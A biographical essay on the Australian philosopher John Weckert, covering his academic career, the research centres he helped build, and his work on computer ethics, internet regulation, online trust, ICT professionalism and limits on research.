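# John Weckert: his career and his work in computer ethics

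## Education, university posts and institutions

John Weckert is an Australian philosopher and an emeritus professor at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales. He trained in analytic philosophy, spent some years on artificial intelligence software for libraries, and from the 1990s worked mainly on the ethics of computing and later of nanotechnology. He helped build a national research centre and an institute that ran conferences, and he founded and edited the journal *NanoEthics*.

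Computer ethics is the study of moral questions raised by the design, use and regulation of computers and networks. It is a branch of applied ethics, which uses moral philosophy to address practical questions in professions, technology and public policy. Weckert set out its range in a 1998 paper that Warren (2006) quotes at length in *Ethics in Information Systems*. Computer systems at work can eliminate jobs, reduce the skill needed in those that remain and let employers monitor their staff. Digital storage makes information easy to copy, which creates problems for intellectual property, and easy to collect and search, which creates problems for privacy. Because the Internet is global, Weckert asked who sets its standards and whether it matters if the United States does. Both criminals and the police use computers, and someone has to decide when preventing crime should take priority over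 privacy.

Weckert held that computer ethics without theory is, in Warren's paraphrase, "mere consciousness raising", and that theory remote from professional practice is a mere intellectual exercise. He considered both useful but insufficient. He also thought that answers must fit existing technology, and that reaching them requires at least computing professionals, philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers. In a 1999 conference paper, Roger Clarke quoted Weckert as an example of an "instrumentalist" approach, one that expects ethical principles to change what people do. That description is fair but incomplete, because in the quoted passage Weckert also insists that a philosophical examination must underpin the practical work.

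### Education and posts

Weckert received a first-class honours degree in philosophy from the University of Adelaide in 1974 and a master's degree in philosophy from La Trobe University in 1977. In 1985 he received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Melbourne and a diploma in computer science from La Trobe. He had taught philosophy since 1975, first as a tutor at Monash University, then as a senior tutor at the University of Western Australia in 1976 and as a lecturer at Melbourne College of Advanced Education from 1977 to 1984. In 1985 his post at the college became a joint one in computing and philosophy. He moved to Charles Sturt as a lecturer in computing in September 1986.

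He became senior lecturer in information technology there in July 1991 and associate professor in 2000, and was Professor of Information Technology in the School of Information Studies from 2003 to 2006. He was later Professor of Computer Ethics in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences, according to *Weckert John*, his member's profile at the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT). From January to March 2004 he was visiting professor of philosophy at Dartmouth College in the United States, the home university of James Moor, with whom he later wrote on nanotechnology. From October to December 2006 he was an Erasmus scholar at NTNU in Trondheim, Norway, and at Linköping University in Sweden.

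Biographies of Weckert are often out of date. IGI Global, which published several of his books, still lists him on its author page, *John Weckert*, as Professor of Information Technology and manager of a research programme, both former posts. Charles Sturt University was calling him emeritus professor by May 2019. Its staff page, also titled *John Weckert*, uses the same title and lists him as a member of a research group in practical ethics. The ethics of new technology is one of that group's strengths, according to the university's *Practical and Public Ethics Research Group (PAPER)*.

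### From philosophy of science to library software

Weckert's first publications were in philosophy and did not deal with computers. In 1984 he wrote on whether relativism refutes itself. In 1986 he published two articles, one on the theory-ladenness of observation (the thesis that what scientists observe depends partly on the theories they already hold) and one on the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, reference and essentialism, the view that things have some of their properties necessarily. In 1990, when he was already publishing on another subject as well, he published an article on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

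Weckert worked on expert systems, programs that apply coded specialist knowledge to a task. Hawks (1994), in *Expert systems in technical services and collection management*, explains their two essential parts. A knowledge base holds the information and strategies needed for the problem, usually drawn from interviews with a specialist, and an inference engine uses them to reach a conclusion. Weckert and Clare Cooper reviewed the literature on such systems in libraries, and with Craig McDonald he edited the proceedings of two conferences that Charles Sturt University held on the subject, in 1990 and 1992. De Silva (1997), in *A Review of Expert Systems in Library and Information Science*, gathered 422 publications and found that their number peaked between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. Only 16 of them concerned Weckert's chosen area, the acquisition of books and the development of collections.

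In 1990 Weckert and Mark Johnston described Selection Advisor, a program they had built to recommend whether a library should buy a particular book or journal. A librarian answered thirty questions about the title, such as whether it was a major critical study or a popular treatment. The program, written in the logic-based language Prolog, assessed the answers under six headings, of which subject was the most important and language the least.

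Hawks reports that Johnston and Weckert hoped small libraries without a full-time specialist could get expert advice from the program, and that large ones would use it as a second opinion to make their choices more consistent. The results did not have to be perfect, since nobody could say what a perfect selection would be. But practising librarians told Johnston and Weckert that they settled most titles quickly while scanning publishers' lists, so answering thirty questions about each title saved no time. The two thought it more promising to run such a program on electronic databases of publications, where it could go through thousands of entries. Hawks found almost no library expert systems in widespread use by 1994, and cited a researcher at Ohio State University who said that people in artificial intelligence had come to regard expert systems as a failure.

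Weckert's work on ethics began with library reference services. In 1993 he and Stuart Ferguson published "Ethics, reference and expert systems" in the *Australian Library Journal*. In 1996 and 1997 he published articles on web censorship and on intellectual property in software, as well as *Computer and Information Ethics*, a book written with the Melbourne philosopher Douglas Adeney. For some time he worked on both ethics and artificial intelligence. An author's note from his years as senior lecturer, reproduced in The Portobello Bookshop's *John Weckert*, lists his main interests as artificial intelligence, "especially knowledge-based systems", and computer ethics, in that order. He was still publishing on artificial intelligence in natural resource management in 1997, but nearly everything he wrote after that year was on ethics.

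### The Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics

Weckert pursued these questions from a computing post until the end of the 1990s, when the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE) gave them a dedicated research centre. Charles Sturt University's *CSU wins $3.7 million boost for research* (1999) reports that the Australian Research Council, the national funding body, awarded more than A$2.6 million in October 1999 to establish CAPPE. It was one of 11 Special Research Centres chosen from over 90 applications, and most of the others were in science and technology. Charles Sturt was to administer the centre from Canberra in partnership with the University of Melbourne, and each university contributed an existing ethics centre.

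Sources give different dates for when the centre started work. ANU Press' *Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE)* gives 2000, while Charles Sturt University's *$2.7 million for philosophy centre* (2003) gives July 2001. The earlier date must be closer, because a university announcement from November 2000 already places Weckert at the centre.

In January 2003, after the centre's first major review, the council confirmed a further A$2.7 million over three years. By then the centre counted more than 34 books and 180 refereed articles and chapters, on topics ranging from criminal justice and political violence to biotechnology and information technology. The Australian National University joined as third partner that August. Charles Sturt University's *Leading philosopher attracted back to Australia* (2003) called the enlarged centre the largest of its kind in the English-speaking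 world, and ANU Press called it the world's largest concentration of applied philosophers. Both the university and the press had an interest in making such claims, but with three universities and two rounds of national funding, the centre was a large undertaking for philosophy.

Weckert was a professorial fellow of the centre and managed its programme on information technology and nanotechnology, subtitled "Ethics of Emergent Technology". The programme's best-documented work is a project on nanotechnology and human enhancement, which received US$250,000 from the US National Science Foundation, according to Charles Sturt University's *CSU's CAPPE receives prestigious American grants* (2006). Weckert told the university's press office that the subject was philosophically interesting because nanotechnology works with matter at a scale of 100 nanometres or less, and at the level of atoms and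 molecules "the distinction between the biological and non-biological starts to break down". If so, it is harder to distinguish a device in the body from the body itself, or an enhanced person from an unenhanced one.

His interests in these years went well beyond nanotechnology. He edited a volume on electronic monitoring in the workplace and, with Emma Rooksby, another on information technology and social justice. He and Rooksby also wrote about digital divides, by which they meant inequalities in access to information and communication technology within or between countries. CAPPE hosted the international Computers and Philosophy conference in Canberra at the end of October 2003, the first time it was held in Australia, and Weckert edited the selected papers with Yeslam Al-Saggaf. The centre continued after his time as a programme manager. Charles Sturt University's *Suzanne Uniacke* lists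 her as its director at the university from July 2013 to December 2016.

### The Australian Institute of Computer Ethics

The Australian Institute of Computer Ethics (AICE) was a much lighter organisation. Weckert wrote its foundation paper in 1998 and directed it jointly with Chris Simpson, a lecturer in information technology at Swinburne University of Technology. In *It Takes More Than Ethics*, Simpson (2001) describes a loose network that ran seminars and international conferences. Its local chapters each worked in their own way, and it preferred to call its supporters "Friends" rather than members. Weckert led the Charles Sturt chapter. Simpson credits him with much of the institute's reach, through his personal links abroad and close ties to the Australian Association for Professional and Applied Ethics, which was also based at Charles Sturt.

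The two directors differed somewhat on the role of moral theory. Simpson built his compulsory ethics course for final-year computing students around self-examination, asking them who they were, what they believed and how they could take on responsibility. He thought courses that opened with moral theory, or "Aristotle & co" as he put it, were a reasonable second step, but that most students were not ready for them. Weckert, by contrast, complained about consciousness raising without theory. They may have had different audiences in mind, since Simpson was talking about undergraduates who had seldom thought formally about ethics and Weckert about the standing of a field of research.

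The institute held its first conference in Melbourne in 1999 and its second at the Australian National University in Canberra on 11 and 12 November 2000. The main record of the second is a Charles Sturt University press announcement issued in the days before it, *Can humanity keep up with computers?* (2003), which appears on the university's website under a later date. The theme was "Computer ethics: why bother?" Jeroen van den Hoven, then at Erasmus University in Rotterdam and later Weckert's co-editor, gave the keynote address, arguing for what he called due moral diligence. Other speakers discussed police computers and privacy, the mapping of crime on the Internet, electronic commerce, the use of computers in schools, and whether companies should use hackers to work on their own security. In his paper, Weckert asked whether research in information technology should be controlled.

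Weckert (2001) begins *Computer Ethics*, his introduction to the selected papers, with the sceptic's case. Computers are everywhere in Australia, nobody could stop their spread even if they wanted to, and politicians and lawyers draft laws where problems arise, so the sceptic asks what is left for ethics to do. The press announcement suggests one reply, which is that the law arrives late because technology was changing faster than government policy. Weckert said that people often introduce technology simply because it is there, before they have thought about the consequences. He wanted more people from the industry, the social sciences and philosophy to look at those consequences, because "there's a lot more to life than technology". This shows that somebody should think about the consequences early, but not that philosophers would do it better than engineers or legislators with more time.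 To show that, Weckert needed the arguments on particular topics that he was making elsewhere.

The conferences continued without depending on their founders. *Preface* (Warren, Wahlstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduces papers from the eighth, held in Melbourne in August 2019 under the slightly wider name of Australasian Institute of Computer Ethics. Privacy and codes of conduct were still regular topics.

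### The Covey Award and younger colleagues

In 2019 Weckert received the Covey Award from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). According to the University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy Professor honoured with prestigious award* (2022), the association set up the prize in 2008 and named it after Preston Covey, a former head of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University. It goes to senior scholars with a substantial record of innovative research in computing and philosophy, who can be nominated by their universities or fellow scholars. The winners listed in IACAP's *The Covey Award* include philosophers of mind such as John Searle and Margaret Boden and, from Weckert's own field, Terrell Bynum (2011), Deborah Johnson (2018) and Helen Nissenbaum (2021). The most recent winner is Gualtiero Piccinini, according to IACAP's *2026 Covey Award Winner* (2026).

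The board gave Weckert the award for his "deep influence on the ethics of information technology" and for fostering the careers of many scholars "by both example and personal influence" (Charles Sturt University, 2019). Weckert said that he had "kept a fairly low profile in recent years" and that the award was "a bit of a surprise". He took it as recognition of both the university and his general work on ethics and technology.

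The board's second reason can be checked against Weckert's list of co-authors. Al-Saggaf wrote with him on online cultural imperialism in 2003 and on political online communities in Saudi Arabia in 2005. In 2011 they published a paper on freedom of expression in Saudi Arabia from individualist and collectivist standpoints. By October 2025 Charles Sturt University listed Al-Saggaf as a professor in its computing school. Oliver Burmeister worked with Weckert on ethics in usability engineering. With two others, they proposed updating the Australian Computer Society's code of ethics in *ICT Integrity* (Bowern, Burmeister and colleagues, 2006). In 2011 Burmeister, Weckert and Kirsty Williamson published a study of older people and universal values. Burmeister also became a professor at Charles Sturt, and he helped edit the papers from the 2019 AICE conference.

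Weckert, Rooksby and Richard Lucas wrote a 2002 article on the digital divide in rural Australia. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists Lucas at Charles Sturt with a doctorate from 2007. A book by Weckert and Lucas on professionalism in the computing industry came out in CAPPE's series in 2013. Rankless' *John Weckert*, an index of publications, also lists a 2012 article he wrote with Laura Cabrera on human enhancement and whether enhanced and unenhanced people would still share enough to understand one another.

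## Internet regulation, trust and the duties of computing professionals

Weckert wrote his first book on computer ethics, *Computer and Information Ethics* (1997), with Douglas Adeney, a moral philosopher who taught at the University of Melbourne. The book applies moral philosophy to practical questions such as privacy, intellectual property and censorship. Weckert returned to censorship and privacy in two papers published in 2000, one on how far a government may control what people publish online and the other on how far an employer may monitor what staff do online.

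### Content regulation and monitoring at work

In 1999 the Australian government introduced a bill to regulate Internet content, and the computer industry protested. Some of its objections were technical, while others appealed to freedom of speech and freedom to access information. Worthington mentions in *Ethics for ICT Professionals* that he had argued for free speech before the Senate on behalf of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the country's professional body for computing. Weckert disagreed with the protesters, and argued in *What is so bad about internet content regulation?* (2000) that a government can justify such regulation even if it is hard to enforce with the technology of the time and slows the Internet down.

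In a conference abstract with almost the same title, *What is so bad about Internet regulation?*, Weckert started from the speech act theory of John Austin. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering and warning. On this view, speech is a kind of conduct and can hurt people as other conduct can, and anyone who wants to exempt it from all regulation has to explain why. Weckert also compared the Internet with print, television and telephones, which all had rules already.

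The comparison is a better reply to the objection from principle than to the practical one, because a foreign website has no licence to lose, as a television station does. Weckert and Lucas (2013), in *Professionalism in the Information and Communication Technology Industry*, later acknowledged that local rules have little power over sites hosted abroad, and that blocking strict enough to work nearly always removes inoffensive material too. They still thought governments should try to limit the worst abuses.

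Weckert was warier of control by employers. He and Seumas Miller, a philosopher who also worked at CAPPE, wrote about the monitoring of employees' email and web use. In *Privacy, the Workplace and the Internet*, Miller and Weckert (2000) treated privacy as a moral right that an employer may sometimes override, though the presumption is against doing so. They rejected many of the usual justifications for monitoring, including its supposed benefits to employees. Weckert regarded neither free speech nor privacy as absolute, but he thought the reasons for interfering were stronger in some cases than in others.

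### Trust between strangers online

Monitoring can also undermine trust, a problem Weckert examined in "Trust in Cyberspace", his chapter in *The Impact of the Internet on Our Moral Lives* (2005), edited by Cavalier. According to a summary on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he held that trust is partly a matter of feeling, so a person can feel that someone is trustworthy without believing it. Trusting also means accepting a risk. Someone who checks everything a friend does has removed that risk and is no longer trusting the friend, so trust requires limits on monitoring.

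Weckert saw trust as harder to establish online because people shared few norms, were often anonymous, and did not meet in person, which made deception easier. He thought the lack of shared norms might be temporary.

A less hopeful view appeared in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (Cambridge University Press, 2008), which Weckert edited with the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. Van den Hoven had given the keynote address at the AICE conference in 2000, and he later took part in Weckert's research project with the ACS, by then as a professor at Delft. The two editors wanted to show that philosophical accounts of justice, property and privacy gain from attention to information technology. They included specialists in computer ethics such as Luciano Floridi and James Moor, but also contributors from well outside the field, among them the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the epistemologist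 Alvin Goldman and the political philosopher Philip Pettit.

Pettit, in *Trust, Reliance, and the Internet*, treats trust as one form of reliance and argues that the Internet is poorly suited to it when people do not otherwise know each other. Online, people can present themselves without the usual marks of age, gender, profession or class, and everybody knows the persona may not match the person. De Laat, in *The Cunning of Internet Trust*, took Pettit's argument to mean that trust between people who meet only online can only be fantasy, and set out to criticise it. Pettit had earlier written that we find people trustworthy because they seem loyal, virtuous or prudent. A stranger's persona offers little evidence of loyalty or virtue. Prudence is different, because an online seller with years of good ratings has something to lose by cheating, whatever the seller's real name is. If so, Pettit's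 doubts apply best to new or disposable identities, and Weckert's guess that some of the obstacles would fade looks reasonable.

In *Comments on "Trust and new communication technologies"* (2010), his response to an article by Charles Ess, Weckert observed that philosophers had first discussed whether online trust was possible, and now discussed how new technologies affected trust in general. He agreed with Ess that the central issue was affordance, meaning what a technology makes easy or hard for people to do.

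### The case for professionalism

In the 2013 volume, Weckert and Lucas apply these ideas about regulation and trust to the people who build and run computer systems. They argue that such people must behave professionally because nobody can regulate them well enough from outside.

They take their account of why regulation is difficult from Michael Kirby, a retired judge of Australia's High Court, who wrote the opening chapter. Kirby quotes an earlier judge's remark that the law follows medical technology "in the rear and limping a little". The problem is worse with computing, because the technology may change again soon after a parliament passes a law about it. National laws also apply only within a country's borders, which hardly limit a network.

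Specialists have power over people who need their knowledge, because those people depend on them and are vulnerable as a result. Weckert and Lucas adopt the political philosopher Robert Goodin's view that we have greater responsibilities towards those who are vulnerable to us. Computing specialists therefore owe their clients more than people ordinarily owe one another. If people in the industry accepted this, the industry should need less regulation.

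Trust also costs less than enforcement. Where people distrust one another, someone has to watch, keep records and check them, and most of this work produces nothing. The editors cite Francis Fukuyama, who compared the cost of police, lawyers and formal rules to a tax on distrust. This adds an economic argument to Weckert's earlier point about monitoring.

Some specialists behave well when nobody is checking because it is right, and some because they fear punishment, but the editors put particular weight on reputation. Most people want others to think well of them, and one way to get a good reputation is to deserve it. The editors admit that this motive can also encourage bad conduct, as when somebody impresses colleagues with a clever but dishonest deal. The desire for esteem therefore needs support from an integrity system, a term they take from Miller for the institutions, roles and procedures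 that secure minimum ethical standards and promote ethical goals. Such a system might include a code of ethics, training, meetings where staff discuss ethical problems, promotion for good conduct and informal penalties for bad conduct. The editors are not quite consistent about whether it includes law. In one introduction they count regulation and formal discipline among the mechanisms, but in another they describe integrity systems as non-legal.

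They concede that their proposal may sound idealistic, and its parts are in some tension. Clients are vulnerable because they cannot judge the work, but for the same reason a careless specialist may enjoy a good reputation among them for years, and their trust does them little harm until the system fails. Reputation among fellow specialists is a better safeguard because they can tell good work from bad, but it works only if they care about the difference.

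### Whether computing is a profession

Weckert and Adeney's chapter in the volume is titled "ICT is not a profession: So what?" (ICT, or information and communication technology, is the usual Australian name for the computing industry and its products.) They start from a common list of criteria for a profession, based on the work of the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson. By these criteria, members of a profession have special knowledge, usually from higher education, autonomy in their work, a formal organisation and a code of ethics, and they serve a social function such as health or justice.

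ICT as a whole is too varied to count as a profession, since it includes programmers, trainers, network specialists and managers. Software engineering comes closest, but its practitioners disagree about whether they have an established body of knowledge. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society based in the United States, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999.

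Weckert and Adeney go further and doubt that professions exist in any interesting sense. Plumbers train for years, decide for themselves how to solve problems, belong to an organisation with a code of ethics, and do work that every city needs, so plumbing is a profession by the usual criteria. Weckert and Adeney remark that the only real difference from medicine or law is that plumbers get dirty, "with real dirt".

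They instead emphasize a professional attitude, which a mechanic can have and a doctor can lack. People with this attitude take pride in their work, look for ways to improve it, consider its place in society and take responsibility for it.

Weckert and Adeney define the responsibility involved fairly exactly. A person is morally responsible for an event if three conditions hold:

- the person caused it, or knowingly let it happen when he or she could have prevented it;
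- the person intended it, or was negligent or careless;
- the person was free to choose otherwise.

A programmer who releases faulty software after skipping the tests meets all three. One who had no choice but to finish in an unreasonably short time bears less responsibility, or none. In a large team, often no single person is to blame for a fault, but Weckert and Adeney argue that the blame can still be divided among its members. The project manager usually bears most of it, and even colleagues who did nothing wrong themselves are accountable to some extent if they tolerated a careless workplace. Weckert and Adeney exempt those who protested, had no influence or could not have known. They do not shift the blame to the company, because in their view only autonomous human beings can be morally responsible.

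Software companies often accept much less responsibility for defects than buyers of a new car or vacuum cleaner expect from a warranty. Weckert and Adeney quote a 2008 licence in which Apple supplied software with all its faults and did not promise to correct them. They acknowledge that thorough testing is difficult and that a fault may lie in the operating system or the hardware, but they still see such disclaimers as a sign that the industry avoids responsibility.

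The plumbing example suggests that whether an occupation is called a "profession" matters little, but it does not show that the right attitude is enough. Weckert and Lucas (2009) pointed out in *The Governance of Information and Communication Technology* that medicine, law, accountancy and plumbing all have regulations about who may do the work, while ICT does not. A householder who trusts a plumber relies partly on those regulations. Weckert and Adeney take no position on whether ICT should have licensing, though they acknowledge that licensing or certification could help protect clients by making workers accountable.

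Two other contributors disagree with Weckert and Adeney. Clive Boughton, a software engineer at the Australian National University, calls ICT a "semi-profession" for now, but thinks it could become a real profession once it has an agreed body of knowledge and an organisation able to enforce good conduct. Lucas, Weckert's co-editor, argues that people in the field cannot even be virtuous as professionals, because computing has no human good of its own, as medicine has health, and contributes to human flourishing only through other fields. Weckert and Adeney could reply that plumbing also serves health indirectly, and that people don't think less of a conscientious plumber for that reason.

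### The survey of the industry

The volume grew out of research project LP0560659, which the Australian Research Council funded with the ACS. Worthington puts its budget at A$900,000 over three years from early 2005. Lucas and Al-Saggaf wrote that the project would produce an integrity system for the whole industry, with a code of ethics, a code of conduct and training material. Al-Saggaf played a large part in the interviews and early analysis. The researchers presented their work at a conference in Canberra in May 2008, and many of the book's chapters began as papers at a project workshop.

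In August 2006 Lucas advertised the project's survey on a mailing list. In *Survey*, he asked readers to pass the invitation on to colleagues and said he knew of no comparable survey. Merkel and Burmeister (2015), in *A code of ethics in IT*, debate whether the ACS code has any force. Burmeister reports there that the survey received only 351 replies in six months, a rate of 1.9 per cent, which implies a pool of about 18,500 people. People who answer a long-running survey on ethics are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it, so the results may well make the industry look more ethical than it is.

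In *Ethics and the ICT Industry*, Lucas and Weckert concluded from a survey and in-depth interviews that few people knew the ACS codes well and that ICT workers had little interest in being seen as professionals. One interviewee said that most people in the industry did not want to be professional. Another said that suppliers often gave customers what they asked for, knowing it was not what they needed. More than 30 per cent of those questioned had not heard of the ACS code, and 23 per cent of public sector workers did not see their work as part of a larger whole.

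The survey also suggested that ethics education had no effect on attitudes or behaviour. *Professional Ethics and Social Issues in Networked Information Systems* adds that respondents born from 1981 onwards had received more of it than their elders, yet thought ethical regulations should matter less. This was awkward for Weckert, since training is a standard part of an integrity system. He and Lucas suspected that courses did not cover the problems people met at work, and recommended changing the courses' content, structure and teachers. They also found the usual objections to licensing or accreditation unconvincing and wanted more research on it, a firmer position than Weckert took with Adeney.

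### Codes without sanctions

A code of ethics is the most visible part of an integrity system, but critics often object that it cannot be enforced. The objection has some force in Australia. Michael Bowern and Burmeister, who both worked on the ACS code, acknowledge in the 2013 volume that about 80 per cent of the country's ICT practitioners do not belong to the society. A member who faces discipline can resign and carry on working, whereas a doctor or lawyer who breaks the rules may lose the right to practise.

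Don Gotterbarn, an American computer ethicist who helped revise the ACM's ethics rules, answers the objection in a chapter on "toothless tigers". He argues that a code also educates members, supports people who want to refuse improper work, and lets the public know what to expect, while a detailed list of punishable acts soon goes out of date. The ACM adopted guidelines in 1966 and an enforceable code in 1974, but took until 1978 to approve a procedure for enforcing it. In 1992 it replaced that code with one that put education first.

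Gotterbarn also shows why publicity matters. In 1972 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up an ethics task force after engineers lost their jobs for reporting problems with San Francisco's new rail system. The task force received no cases until the IEEE told its members about it in 1978, after which it received eleven.

But Gotterbarn does support sanctions. He wants professional societies to publish the names of members they expel, and criticises the ACS for describing breaches only in general terms. Publishing names would damage the members' reputations, which is the penalty Weckert and Lucas rely on. Employers can also enforce a code when a society cannot. Gotterbarn mentions an aerospace firm that dismissed 28 software engineers for violating its ethics policy, though he adds that they could easily find other jobs.

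The editors answer partly with empirical evidence, citing a review by Karen Mather of 24 studies. Fifteen supported codes, and the other nine were negative, equivocal or did not address whether codes worked. In one of the favourable studies, employees of companies with a code judged their colleagues and managers to be more ethical, and having a code seemed to matter more than what was in it. This is weak support, because the study measured opinions about colleagues as well as behaviour, and companies that already care about ethics may be the ones that write codes. Chris Cowton and Paul Thompson compared banks and found no statistically significant difference in conduct. The editors accept that the evidence is indecisive and that most of it comes from companies, not professional societies. Their better answer is that a code was never meant to work alone, but as part of an integrity system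 that also includes training, rewards and discipline.

Weckert also worked on improving the ACS code. In 2006 Bowern, Weckert and other colleagues complained that it was not specific enough and gave members no way to decide when two of its principles conflicted. The society had last revised the code in 1985. Its ethics committee then held focus groups at branches around the country, reserving the Western Australia branch to check the finished draft. Members wanted the code to mention the environment, which had not come up in 1985, and one session dealt entirely with issues that women in the society raised, including discrimination at work.

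The new code appeared in 2010 with six values. The public interest takes priority over the other five, which are honesty, competence, professionalism, members' continued professional development and a better quality of life for the people their work affects. This priority settles some of the conflicts criticised in the 2006 paper, but not those between other values, such as honesty and quality of life. Committee members had also written case studies to make the code's clauses more concrete. The society put these on its website, and some universities used them in teaching.

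In 2015 Burmeister, who had chaired the revision, still preferred encouragement to punishment. He reported that the society was developing an online ethics test, based on real cases, that it planned to require members with certified professional status to take each year. A 2013 survey had drawn 2,315 replies in two months, a response rate of 12.4 per cent, and he took this as a sign that ICT professionals had become much more interested in ethics. He may have been right, but better publicity for the survey could also explain the response.

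## Whether some research should be restricted

The codes that Weckert worked on guide people in jobs they have already accepted. He had earlier asked, at the AICE conference in 2000, whether computer scientists should refuse some kinds of work. He published his answer the following year.

### Two warnings from computer scientists

Weckert's *IT Research and Development* (2001) starts with two people from the field who thought some work should not go ahead. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, warned in the 1970s against two kinds of computer application. He called the first kind obscene, and gave as examples connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, and using a computer in any role that requires respect, understanding and love between people. The second kind had side effects that were plainly irreversible and not entirely foreseeable.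 He thought computer scientists should avoid both kinds, or at least approach them with the utmost caution.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and destroy on a huge scale. He feared that knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction. He thought the only realistic course was to give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

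To assess these warnings, Weckert separates knowledge from the method of gaining it and from its uses. A method is wrong if it harms people, and people should avoid harmful uses unless some greater good justifies the harm. But he finds it hard to make sense of knowledge that is bad in itself, and harder to find an example. Any case for forbidding knowledge therefore has to be based on its consequences. This reasoning leaves out part of Weizenbaum's complaint, since he thought some projects should disgust any civilised person, whether or not they did harm.

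Weckert divides the consequences into physical and mental ones. Knowledge causes physical harm only when someone uses it. Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and a ban would sacrifice the good ones. But some knowledge will almost certainly be used for harm, and preventing the knowledge may be the only way to prevent that harm. Mental harm does not require use, because simply knowing something may make life worse. Weckert quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who thought that human life depends on uncertainty about some fundamental matters and that without it we would be a different sort of being.

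### Baltimore's case for free inquiry

The American biologist David Baltimore argued in 1979 that nobody should steer basic research from outside. Weckert answers four of Baltimore's arguments.

Baltimore called the first mistake the "Error of Futurism", the belief that we can predict the results of research well enough to make sensible decisions about it. Weckert agrees that prediction is risky, and gives the example of Weizenbaum, who had said that research on speech recognition could have no useful consequences. By 2001 it was helping people with certain disabilities to use computers. But we often have to act on uncertain predictions, and Weckert sees no reason to make an exception for research. He is right, but his example supports Baltimore's position more than his own, because if people had followed Weizenbaum's advice, disabled users would have gone without a valuable tool and nobody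 would have known that it was possible.

The second argument, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that free expression lets new ideas develop, gives people more choices and makes life richer. Weckert accepts this but replies, much as he did on Internet content, that freedom is one good among several and that we already restrict actions likely to harm others.

Baltimore also feared that repression in science would spread and leave society more frightened than strong. Weckert points out that civilised societies already restrict some experiments on human subjects and forbid drunk driving, and that such rules reduce fear. But these rules limit what people do, and Baltimore was worried about authorities deciding what people may find out. Weckert extends his argument to knowledge only when it is closely tied to probable harm, so his reply does not support wider control.

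Finally, science is unpredictable, so research that nobody thought to ban may still produce the forbidden knowledge. Weckert answers that a ban can make a discovery less likely even if it cannot rule the discovery out.

Baltimore admitted that his arguments weaken as research moves towards applications, so Weckert, by concentrating on pure research, took on the case where control is hardest to defend. Baltimore also claimed that any criteria for restricting research will express the dominant ideology of the time. Weckert does not answer this claim, though it matters once somebody has to apply his own rule.

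### The shifting burden of proof

Weckert concludes that restricting research is sometimes permissible and may even be obligatory. He has two intuitions about who should have to prove their case. Because freedom of research is valuable, the burden should fall on people who want to restrict it. But if they have already shown that a project will probably hurt someone, it seems wrong to let it continue while they look for more evidence. He reconciles the two by putting them in order:

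1. Researchers may go ahead without first justifying their work.
2. Opponents can make a prima facie case, one that stands unless somebody answers it, that the research is dangerous.
3. If they succeed, the burden of proof passes to the supporters, and the research must not begin or continue until they have made a good case that it is safe.

Weckert leaves the standard of proof unclear. At one point opponents have to show that the research "will most likely cause harm", and at another only that it is dangerous. A project with a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is dangerous, but it will most likely cause no harm. Joy's fears might meet only the second standard. The rule also requires supporters to prove that the research is safe, and it doesn't mention benefits. Read strictly, it would stop risky work on a disease even if the work would probably save far more lives than it endangered,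 although Weckert accepts elsewhere in the paper that a greater good can justify some harm.

His own example concerns mental harm. He imagines that researchers have learned to build machines whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from that of humans, and that these machines are obviously purely deterministic and have no free will. Weckert says we would have to see ourselves differently, and wonders whether we could cope.

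Under the rule, the researchers can start without first justifying their work. Their opponents have to show that the work is likely to produce such machines, that people would conclude that they lack free will themselves, and that believing this would harm them. Each step is open to dispute. A machine without free will that behaved exactly like a person would show that such behaviour does not require free will, but not that people lack it. Many philosophers think that free will is compatible with determinism, and they would reject the description of the machines as lacking free will. Weckert says only that there is a plausible argument for forbidding such knowledge.

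If the opponents made their case, the researchers would find it very difficult to answer. They would need evidence that people could live well with the knowledge, and the obvious way to get it is to tell some people and see what happens. That would expose the subjects to the harm in question, and the news would be hard to contain. Engineers can at least test a dangerous machine in a closed laboratory. For mental harm, whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose, so the most important decision is when that burden shifts.

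### Accountability and the duty of care

Even where nobody restricts research, scientists may have to answer for its results. Weckert borrows four meanings of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A network manager is responsible for a network because it is part of the job. Someone who knowingly copies an infected file is responsible for the virus in the sense of having caused it. A hacker who changes student grades is responsible in the sense of being liable to punishment or blame. People are also responsible for what they do in the sense that they were able to choose. Weckert is mainly interested in liability, which he connects with accountability.

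Weckert sets three conditions for accountability: a person must have caused the event or knowingly allowed it, must have intended it or been careless, and must have been free to choose. He and Adeney later applied the same conditions to programmers. Few scientists intend the harm their discoveries lead to, so for them the possibility of carelessness matters most.

Weckert appeals to the duty of care, quoting Lord Atkin, a British judge who ruled in 1932 that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours. Atkin defined neighbours as people so closely and directly affected by an act that one ought to have them in mind when acting. Weckert argues that professionals have such a duty because they claim a special status in society, particularly with respect to trust, and that status brings special responsibilities. Scientists are professionals,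 so they have the duty too.

The legal model fits some kinds of research better than others. A team testing a medical device can identify its neighbours, but a mathematician whose theorem helps somebody build a weapon thirty years later cannot. *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down?*, an article on biofuels, raises a similar difficulty for responsible innovation. People are usually responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, but the consequences of innovation are often hard to foresee. The duty of care can still require scientists to look for likely harms before they start, but it cannot make them accountable for harms that a careful search would have missed.

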